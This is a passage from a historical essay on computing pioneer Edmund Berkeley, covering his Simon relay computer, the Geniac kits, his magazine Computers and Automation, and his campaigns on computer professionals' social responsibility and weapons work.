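The wiring between the computing registers does the sum, without a separate instruction. The right-hand relay of C5 switches on if exactly one of the two right-hand digits is 1. For 01 and 10, those digits are 1 and 0, so the relay switches on. The left-hand relay switches on if there is an odd number of 1s among the two left-hand digits and the carry from the right. The left-hand digits are 0 and 1 and there is no carry, so this relay switches on too, and C5 holds 11. Each cycle takes about a second, so the whole job takes about four seconds.

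These rules are statements in Boole's algebra, which Berkeley noted could check such circuits. He could now show a reader in a few pages what he had wanted to do for tabulator wiring in 1941.

### Building Simon

Work on a real Simon began in 1949 and ended in April 1950. Lott and Gulbronson credit the work to William A. Porter, a skilled mechanic, and Robert A. Jensen and Andrew Vall, graduate students in electrical engineering at Columbia University. Some accounts mention only the students, but the Computer History Museum's *Simon 1 relay logic machine, 1950* lists Porter as the manufacturer. The museum gives Simon's dimensions as 5 by 24 by 16 inches, which is just over a cubic foot and about a quarter of the space Berkeley had predicted.

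The museum and Montfort say that Simon cost about $600, while other accounts put the cost of the parts at less than $300. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes labor. In the book, Berkeley estimated that Simon would need about 50 relays at $5 to $10 each, or $250 to $500 in total. A parts total below $300 would therefore have required cheap relays and little spending on other parts.

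Columbia exhibited the machine that spring, and Berkeley and Jensen's article about it was the cover story of *Radio-Electronics* in October 1950, as a transcript on the vintage-computing page *Simon* shows. It was the first of 13 articles. The introduction to a reprint of Berkeley and Jensen (1951), *How an Electronic Brain Works*, dates the first part to September, but the fourth part appeared in January 1951, so a monthly series must have begun in October. By January the series had moved on to long division with relays, and it later covered electronic circuits. Berkeley also sold plans for building the machine and was still revising them in 1955.

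Some writers call Simon the first personal computer, as does *Edmund Berkeley Designs & Builds Simon, the First Personal Computer*, from History of Information. The case for the label is that Simon was small, followed a program automatically, and was cheap enough for a determined amateur to build. Montfort thinks the label is a stretch, because a machine limited to four numbers could do little useful work. It could not keep an address book, one of the personal uses Berkeley had suggested for computers. Simon's instructions also only moved information between registers, and none could make it jump to another part of the program.

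Berkeley's own words count against the label too. In *Simple Simon* (1950), his article for *Scientific American*, he wrote, "Some day we may even have small computers in our homes". He probably would not have written this if he thought he had just built one. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his more modest hopes for Simon: that it could grow, that amateurs might take up small mechanical brains as they had radio sets and telescopes, and that it might start discussion of what such machines meant for society. Simon was a very good teaching computer, and Montfort reasonably counts it as an ancestor of the Altair 8800, the hobbyist's computer of the 1970s.

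### Squee, Geniac and Brainiac

Simon could act only by lighting lamps. Berkeley was also interested in what he called robot machines, which join a machine that thinks to a machine that acts. His best-known example was Squee, a robot squirrel that *Popular Science* presented in 1952 as hunting for its own food.

His kits reached further into ordinary homes. In 1955 he and Oliver Garfield began selling the Geniac, a kit with six hardboard discs, a flashlight battery, small bulbs and wire. The buyer fitted metal jumpers to each disc to make a rotary switch with several positions, which connected some wires and disconnected others as it turned.

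A buyer could learn from the kit how to wire "and" and "or" as circuits, and it came with a copy of Claude Shannon's paper on the subject. In one project, the user answered five questions by setting two-way switches, and a "more masculine" or "more feminine" bulb lit up depending on which kind of answer came up at least three times. The questions are dated, but the circuit is a good exercise because the five switches have 32 possible settings, and the wiring must bring current to the right bulb for each.

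The Geniac could not show how a computer carries out a series of steps. It had no relays and no memory, so the operator had to work through the steps by following printed directions. Its manual called Geniacs "simple electric brain machines", but they did not meet Berkeley's 1949 definition, which required automatic transfer of information and control over the sequence of operations. Berkeley and Garfield fell out, and in 1958 Berkeley released a nearly identical kit called Brainiac.

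Meanwhile he kept writing books. *Computers: Their Operations and Applications* came out in 1956, and later titles covered symbolic logic, the programming language LISP, and mathematics for "the intelligent nonmathematician". The IEEE Computer Society credits the 1956 book and 13 others with sales of more than $110,000. That averages only about $8,000 a book, so the figure may be the number of copies sold.

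### From a roster to a magazine

Berkeley's longest undertaking began in September 1951 as a list for sale, "Roster of Organizations in the Computing Machinery Field", which named some 75 organizations in seven pages of purple duplicator print. It grew into a quarterly, *The Computing Machinery Field*, which Berkeley and Associates began to publish six times a year in January 1953. The January issue still had a roster, but it also had articles about computers on election night and what computers do. The second was by Samuel Williams, "as told to" Berkeley. Williams had disapproved of Berkeley's new society in 1947 but was by then its president.

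The magazine became *Computers and Automation* with its March 1953 issue, according to CRL's catalog record *Computers and automation*, and later became a monthly. History of Information's *Edmund Berkeley Publishes "Computing Machinery Field", the First Journal on Electronic Computing* dates the magazine's start to October 1952 but also mentions three quarterly issues before the change of name. Three quarterly issues would not fit between October and March, so the magazine must have started earlier.

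Whether Berkeley's magazine was the first computer magazine depends on the definition. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books calls it the first popular one but notes that the specialist journal *Mathematical Tables and Aids to Computation* had been appearing since 1943. Berkeley's was probably the first periodical to cover computers as a field and an industry for anyone who wanted to subscribe.

The magazine was useful partly because it remained a directory. Its 1957 *Who's Who in the Computer Field* had more than 12,000 entries. One reader wrote in 1961 that many of the articles were "far above my head" but that several in every issue made very good sense.

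The 1961 masthead of *Computers and Automation* lists Neil D. Macdonald as an assistant editor, but this was one of Berkeley's pen names. For the April 1962 issue, Berkeley explained what an automatic computer is under Macdonald's name and how much power computers provide under his own. He was still setting number puzzles as Macdonald in 1973.

### Computer art and political assassinations

In January 1963 Berkeley put a computer-made picture by Efraim Arazi on the magazine's cover, and that year he started an annual computer art contest. The winner usually appeared on the August cover, according to Reichardt. Several winners became well known. A. Michael Noll of Bell Laboratories won in 1965 with a computer picture in the style of Piet Mondrian. *Michael Noll's "Human or Machine"* (History of Information) reports that most people who saw it beside a real Mondrian preferred Noll's and took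 it for the Mondrian. Frieder Nake of Stuttgart won in 1966, and *Studio International* (1967) reproduced his picture. The contest gave engineers and artists a place to show computer art several years before the large museum exhibitions.

The magazine's next departure from ordinary computer news was less good for its reputation. In May 1970 *Computers and Automation* ran a 32-page article by Richard E. Sprague, a computer consultant, on the photographs of President Kennedy's assassination. Sprague claimed that at least four gunmen had fired, that Lee Harvey Oswald was not one of them, and that more than 50 people had taken part in the conspiracy.

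The article was subtitled "The Application of Computers to the Photographic Evidence", but its conclusions had not come from computers. In July, *Computers and Automation* (1970) reported only that work on the computer analysis had started. In the same issue, Berkeley listed the press reports of the article and marked about a dozen headlines as incorrect, including "Computer Says 4 Gunmen Shot JFK", though the subtitle made the newspapers' mistake understandable.

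Berkeley then accused the press of suppressing the story. His evidence was that newspapers in 18 states, counting Washington, D.C., had reported it, but apparently none in 17 large cities had. He suggested that the cause was either an organized understanding or a shared attitude. He also repeated a rumor that CIA agents had been placed in several cities to block such news, though he admitted that it was unproved and possibly "foolish and alarmist". His own table shows that the Associated Press and United Press International had both distributed the story, which is hard to reconcile with organized suppression, and editors may simply not have believed it.

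He was especially suspicious of *The New York Times*, because its news service had sent out a fuller report than the paper later printed. In a letter in a later issue of *Computers and Automation*, a reader explained that the service also distributed articles from *The Washington Post*, and that the report had come from the *Post*.

Sprague's catalog of about 510 photographs and film sequences has outlasted his theory. The National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* describes a collection of his papers in which the images still have the numbers he published in the magazine.

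Berkeley compared a magazine to a smorgasbord and told readers who disliked the Kennedy articles to skip them, but he kept publishing them. The December 1971 issue of *Computers and Automation* had another one next to an article on building your own computer. In October 1973, *Computers and Automation and People* ran "The Framing of Lee Harvey Oswald" and "Nixon and the Mafia" along with a guide to remote terminals. It also advertised a second Berkeley periodical, *The Notebook on Common Sense*, which offered 71 recipes for being silly and advice on preventing mistakes.

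The magazine had added "and People" to its title that year and now promised "the pursuit of truth in input, output, and processing, for the benefit of people". Berkeley later shortened the name to *Computers and People*. He eventually became editor emeritus because of ill health, but he contributed until the January–February 1988 issue, shortly before his death.

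## Warnings about the use of computers, 1949–1988

Berkeley devoted the last chapter of *Giant Brains* to how society might control the machines the book described. He called control "the most important of all our questions", but told readers who found the chapter out of place in a scientific book to skip it.

### The control chapter of Giant Brains

Berkeley began by rejecting the view that no control is necessary. A machine that only thinks seems harmless because it just takes in and puts out information, which is an arrangement of marks. But he argued that people build such machines because they want to act on the answers. A guided missile, for example, carries a mechanical brain only so that it can hit its target. He therefore wrote mainly about robot machines, which can act as well as think.

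This argument is strongest for the missile and weaker for a general-purpose calculator, which can solve a weapons problem one day and a medical problem the next. Such a machine will certainly be used for something, but its designer may not know what.

Berkeley then retold *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, the 1921 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and asked how much of their warnings to believe. He doubted that robot machines would ever threaten people of their own free will. He thought the danger would come when antisocial people got access to the controls. He also thought nobody could escape this danger, because people could not return to a simpler past and a plane flying at 300 miles an hour could travel between any two places on earth in under 48 hours. Scientists had already used mechanical brains for problems about atomic explosives and guided missiles.

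The other danger was unemployment, and Berkeley's example was a vending machine that held 96 books and sold them for a quarter each. He asked what an employee should do when a machine makes years of skill worthless, and how a businessman can sell his goods if half his customers lose their jobs to machines. He expected the same kind of unemployment as earlier machinery had caused, but considerably more.

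Berkeley first set out the remedies he would propose "if men were reasonable". Private companies would own most robot machines under public regulation, as they did railroads and life insurance. The Department of Defense would closely control guided missiles and automatic gunfire. An international agency, perhaps part of the United Nations, would inspect factories anywhere in the world that could make such weapons. The agency would also inspect the problems people ran on giant brains, because these machines could help design weapons of mass destruction.

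To deal with unemployment, Berkeley wanted a rule for dividing the profits from robot machines between their inventors and the rest of society, with provision for displaced workers, scientific research and lower prices. To show that a huge increase in output was possible, he noted that the American index of industrial production had risen from 109 in 1939 to 239 in 1943, while employment had grown from 45 million to 52.5 million. These figures are also some evidence against his fear of unemployment, since employment rose by 17% while output more than doubled. But the government was buying much of that output for the war, so the figures don't settle the businessman's question.

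Inspecting the problems would have been especially difficult, because an inspector would have to work out what the numbers on a tape stood for, and the owner might not want to explain. There were few giant brains in 1949, but the number grew quickly. A census by the consultants John Diebold and Associates, which *Computers and Automation* reprinted in May 1958, counted nearly 6,000 American-made digital computers in use, excluding the special military ones.

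Berkeley admitted that people are usually not reasonable, and he described three obstacles to control. He worried least about ignorance, because the public was eager to learn. He thought prejudice was much worse and compared it to an infectious disease that people develop when others deprive them of something they need and then give them someone to hate. His cure was to win the patient's trust and ask questions until the patient saw through his own beliefs. This might work for one person, but Berkeley did not explain how to treat a whole country. The third obstacle was a narrow point of view, since most people's loyalties never grow beyond their family, their nation, or some group in between.

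Berkeley concluded that no existing group had both the vision and the power to solve the problem. He proposed a public commission to study robot machines and exercise some control over them, and he asked individuals to take more responsibility in the meantime.

### The locksmith

In 1958 Berkeley put this request directly to computer people. The Soviet Union had launched the first Sputnik the previous October, and both superpowers were developing intercontinental missiles. In the January issue of his magazine, Berkeley, writing as Neil Macdonald, asked whether computers and the weapons they guided were "a curse or a blessing". A February editorial, "Cooperation in Horror", called for a general discussion of the profession's responsibilities.

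In April he asked some 18,000 computer people whether the magazine should discuss the subject. In the first two weeks, 118 voted to discuss it, 83 voted to stick to technical matters, and 16 gave other views. Berkeley concluded that most of his readers wanted the discussion. The evidence was thin, because only about 1% of the people he wrote to had voted. His letter also offered new subscriptions, so many recipients may not have been readers.

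He answered the objectors with a parable in *Computers and Automation* that May, again writing as Macdonald. A stranger asks a skilled locksmith to make a key for a safe but refuses to say whose safe it is. The stranger offers good pay, any tools the locksmith wants, and permission to publish papers that do not reveal too much. The locksmith must go to the safe blindfolded. He agrees because he reasons that the stranger would only hire someone else if he refused. After several years he opens the safe, and the stranger pays him and warns him to keep quiet. A few weeks later the locksmith reads in the newspaper that the safe held a guiding mechanism for flying weapons. The stranger can now destroy any person or city in the world, and he demands that everyone obey him.

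Berkeley compared computer scientists who build guidance systems for missiles with hydrogen bombs to locksmiths. He argued that they have a duty to examine their customers, just as a locksmith must make sure a customer has a right to open a safe. He suggested tests for judging two countries in an arms race, such as whether one had surrounded the other with bases and whether its economy could do without preparations for war.

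The parable is a good criticism of people who accept secret work without asking what it is for. It fits American missile engineers less well, because they knew they were working for the government and that its declared purpose was to deter an attack. Berkeley thought the Nuremberg trial had settled whether the stranger was a criminal. But the judgment he quoted condemned starting an aggressive war, and a country may build missiles without intending to start one. His own tests would also be unnecessary if the trial had settled the question.

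Berkeley also did not fully answer the locksmith's excuse. He wrote that the safe could not be opened without the computer scientist. This is true of computer scientists as a group, but the stranger could replace any one who refused. Refusal would work only if many of them refused together, which may be why Berkeley ended the article by calling for a committee.

Berkeley had a better argument, which applied even when the customer was not a criminal. He imagined four computer scientists, each with an excuse. The first works on warning radar, which is purely defensive. The second helps to shoot down enemy missiles, the third guides missiles that his country would launch only in retaliation, and the fourth does calculations for poison gas that his country would use only if the enemy did. Then a computer fails, or someone mistakes a meteor for a missile, and at least 20 million people die. William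 Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, had recently warned of such an accident.

Louis Sutro, a reader in Massachusetts, replied in the same issue that automatic controls might help prevent a war, because engineers could build redundancy into both sides' missile controls so that one failure would not launch a missile. This is a serious objection to telling engineers to quit, since an engineer who makes a warning system more reliable reduces the risk that worried Pickering. It is a weaker defense of building the missiles, and making both sides' controls safer would have required Soviet cooperation.

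The magazine depended partly on advertising from the weapons business. The page that carried Berkeley's quotations about Nuremberg also carried an advertisement from Space Technology Laboratories seeking mathematicians to work on the Air Force's ballistic missile program. Berkeley took a commercial risk by printing the article, and one reader at an MIT laboratory telephoned to say he planned to have the laboratory's subscription canceled.

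In December the *Journal of Machine Accounting* reprinted about 15 of the article's 70 or so paragraphs, with a rebuttal by its editor, Charles Johnson. Johnson called Macdonald presumptuous for assuming that computer scientists could regulate the behavior of the rest of the world. Macdonald had not claimed this, and he demanded that the journal print his reply and the whole article. Johnson refused, but apologized for misspelling Macdonald's name. Berkeley published the exchange in *Computers and Automation* in May 1959, along with a letter he had written to himself as Macdonald, which called Johnson's conduct "thoroughly unfair and un-American". The grievance was reasonable, but the pen name made it look as though two people were making Berkeley's case.

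### What other editors thought

In September 1958 Berkeley asked the editors of 92 technical and trade magazines whether they would publish discussion of scientists' social responsibility. He reported the replies in the December issue of *Computers and Automation*:

| Answer | Magazines |
|---|---|
| Yes | 20 |
| Other views, "essentially yes" | 10 |
| Other views, "essentially no" | 6 |
| No | 13 |
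| No usable reply | 43 |

Berkeley was surprised that about 60% of those who answered would print such discussion at least occasionally. The 30 favorable replies came from only a third of the magazines he had asked, and some were barely favorable. The reply from *Physics Today* was yes, but "very rarely". He counted *Machine Design* as essentially a yes, although its editor wrote that the statement against discussion came closer to his policy. The mathematician Richard Hamming, who edited the *Journal of the Association for Computing Machinery*, had never received a paper on the subject and thought he would probably hold one to a much higher standard than usual.

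The survey is more useful for the reasons the editors gave. The editor of *Chemical Week* thought that scientists had the same responsibility as doctors, lawyers or businessmen, and disliked attempts to make scientists seem wiser. The editor of *Ceramic Industry* wrote that if the social sciences did not catch up soon, nobody would be left to worry about the physical sciences. The editor of *Missiles & Rockets* simply answered yes.

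### The ACM committee

Berkeley also took the question to the ACM, which he had started eleven years earlier. On June 2, 1958, he wrote to its secretary, Jack Moshman, asking for a committee to study whether computer scientists had a special responsibility like the one atomic scientists had accepted. He wanted the committee to recommend useful applications too, such as ways to reduce unemployment in that year's recession.

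Longo reconstructs the committee's work from its letters and dates its formation to September, but Berkeley gave the date as June in his letter to the magazine editors. The ACM may have approved the committee in June and chosen the members later. Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania was chairman, and the other members were Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University, Mel Shader of IBM and Berkeley.

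Gorn had doubts from the start. In his letter of welcome, he noted that many ACM members did government work and that questions of patriotism would arise. He thought the ACM had "a purely scientific function" and should explore what computers could do, whether or not others used them for good. Jacobson was willing for the ACM to discuss applications, as long as it relied on education and persuasion. But he thought computers were on the whole a social good, and that people could be loyal to the United Nations only after accepting their loyalty to their own country.

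Berkeley replied that the ACM had members in several countries and that intercontinental missiles would not work without computer scientists. When the committee met on October 1, it considered the objection that people would make weapons with or without computers. Berkeley was more interested in what only a computer could do. He described a machine, not yet built, that would learn a person's needs and interests and choose what they should read. He thought it could have serious social consequences even though it did not "compute" in the ordinary sense.

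Gorn had a strong case. Members who disagreed about defense could still work together on computing, and their knowledge of computers did not qualify them to decide how a country should protect itself. If the ACM condemned missile work, it would also condemn many of its own members. In Berkeley's favor, computer people knew better than almost anyone how their machines failed. If they said nothing when governments connected those machines to nuclear weapons, the public might never hear about the risk from people who understood it. A committee could warn of the risk without telling members how to vote or where to work.

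The committee's report of November 19 was a compromise. It said that its assignment did not include recommending an official position for the ACM, and it placed the responsibility on individuals. It found that a computer person

- cannot rightly ignore his social responsibilities;
- cannot rightly delegate them;
- cannot rightly neglect to think about how his special role can benefit or harm society;
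- cannot rightly avoid deciding between responsibilities that conflict.

The report listed research on cancer and mental illness, solving city traffic problems and translating scientific writing as examples of desirable work. Its undesirable example was Pickering's prediction that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would make the decision to destroy an enemy nation. Longo takes this as a clear condemnation of missile guidance, but Pickering was describing the decision to launch, and a guidance system steers a missile after that decision. An engineer could oppose automatic launching and still work on guidance, so the example left much of the disagreement between Berkeley and Jacobson unresolved.

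The ACM Council tabled the report. Gorn explained on December 11 that the Council had not had enough time to study it, which is believable because the committee had finished the text only about three weeks earlier. Berkeley complained that the report was "bottled up" and printed it in his magazine in February 1959 without waiting for the Council to accept it.

The Council accepted the report on March 4, according to the May issue of *Computers and Automation*. It also defeated a motion to discharge the committee, which stayed on standby as the report had recommended. Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer on the Council, had warned that some foreign authorities might treat the ACM's publications differently, for example in setting postal rates, if the publications contained such material. Berkeley thought this was far-fetched.

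The ACM took up the subject again at its 1962 national conference, where Berkeley and Jacobson both took part in *Social aspects and responsibilities (A Panel Session)* (Brown, Abt and colleagues, 1962), which dealt with computers in advanced defense systems.

### Peace work and the question of a loyalty hearing

Outside the profession, Berkeley worked with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Longo dates his antiwar activity from 1958, ten years after the disputed hazards study at the Prudential, and says he was on SANE's national board by 1959, but does not credit him with any particular SANE campaign or policy. Berkeley also worked with a Boston disarmament committee and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization.

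Berkeley's politics could have attracted official attention. In his Harvard class report of 1955, he wrote that the Russians would never start a shooting war with the United States. He thought that, over the next hundred years, they could win just by letting Americans go on watching television. Longo implies that Berkeley faced a closed loyalty hearing by citing his case as an example of hearings held "in secured rooms away from the public eye". Longo worked from Berkeley's papers and may have had a document in mind, but he does not say in the chapter who held the hearing, when it took place or how it ended, so it is better treated as possible than as established.

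Berkeley's views on military work seem to have hardened over time. In *Giant Brains*, he wanted the Department of Defense to control guided missiles, a proposal at odds with pacifism. In a 1952 magazine article, he wrote that he did not wish "to be contaminated with classified information". This remark shows that he disliked secrecy, though the IEEE Computer Society takes it as a sign of pacifism, and Longo writes that he chose a pacifist's path after the war. His attacks on weapons work itself came later.

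### The anniversary speech

Berkeley made the best-known of these attacks in August 1972, at the ACM's 25th anniversary dinner in Boston. The organizers had invited him to speak on "Horizons", although some members wanted him kept off the program.

He spoke for less than seven minutes. Longo, quoting the evening's toastmaster, Eric Weiss, writes that Berkeley predicted humanity would be extinct within 500 years. He cited nuclear weapons and irreversible changes to the environment, including rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the ACM was not investigating whether computer applications were good or evil. He said that the use of computers in the Vietnam War made him ashamed to belong to the field, and that people who worked on military uses should quit their jobs. He criticized Honeywell by name for "atrocity engineering" in designing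 antipersonnel bombs.

Grace Hopper, who had worked with Berkeley in Aiken's laboratory and was now a naval officer, walked out while he was speaking. Longo opens the story with "a stream of people" leaving, but Weiss, who was there, wrote that "several prominent members" followed her. When Berkeley finished, Weiss proposed a toast to "Ed Berkeley, founder of ACM!" and those who remained drank to him. Forty years later, Weiss told Longo that he had overheard Berkeley tell his wife that the people there believed two contradictory things at once.

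In June 1988 the ACM's own journal, *Communications of the ACM*, published an obituary by Jim Adams that described both the speech and the walk-out. The IEEE Computer Society is therefore wrong, at least after 1988, to say that the ACM "never publicly referred to his speech in any way". Its biography of Berkeley lists the obituary among its sources. In a passage that Longo quotes, Adams wrote that Berkeley "picked up an armload of verbal baseball bats" and hardly missed any of his favorite targets. The ACM may have kept silent for the first 16 years, but the trade newspaper *Computerworld* had put the speech on its front page within weeks. In 2015 the ACM also published Longo's full biography, *Edmund Berkeley and the Social Responsibility of Computer Professionals*.

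### The last warnings

Berkeley went on making the same case in his magazine. The March 1976 issue of *Computers and People* carried his article "The Social Responsibilities of Computer People", which had almost the same title as the 1958 report. It also advertised his book of parables, *Ride the East Wind*.

His last warning appeared in the January–February 1988 issue, in a note that the IEEE Computer Society reproduces. He wrote that there would be "zero computer field and zero people" after a nuclear holocaust and the nuclear winter that followed. He did not mention unemployment, the other danger he had described in 1949. He treated computers as part of the weapons, writing that every American and Soviet city was now "a multiply-computerized target". He called for thought, discussion and action to prevent the disaster, and wrote that "learning to live together" was the biggest variable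 in the future of the computer field.
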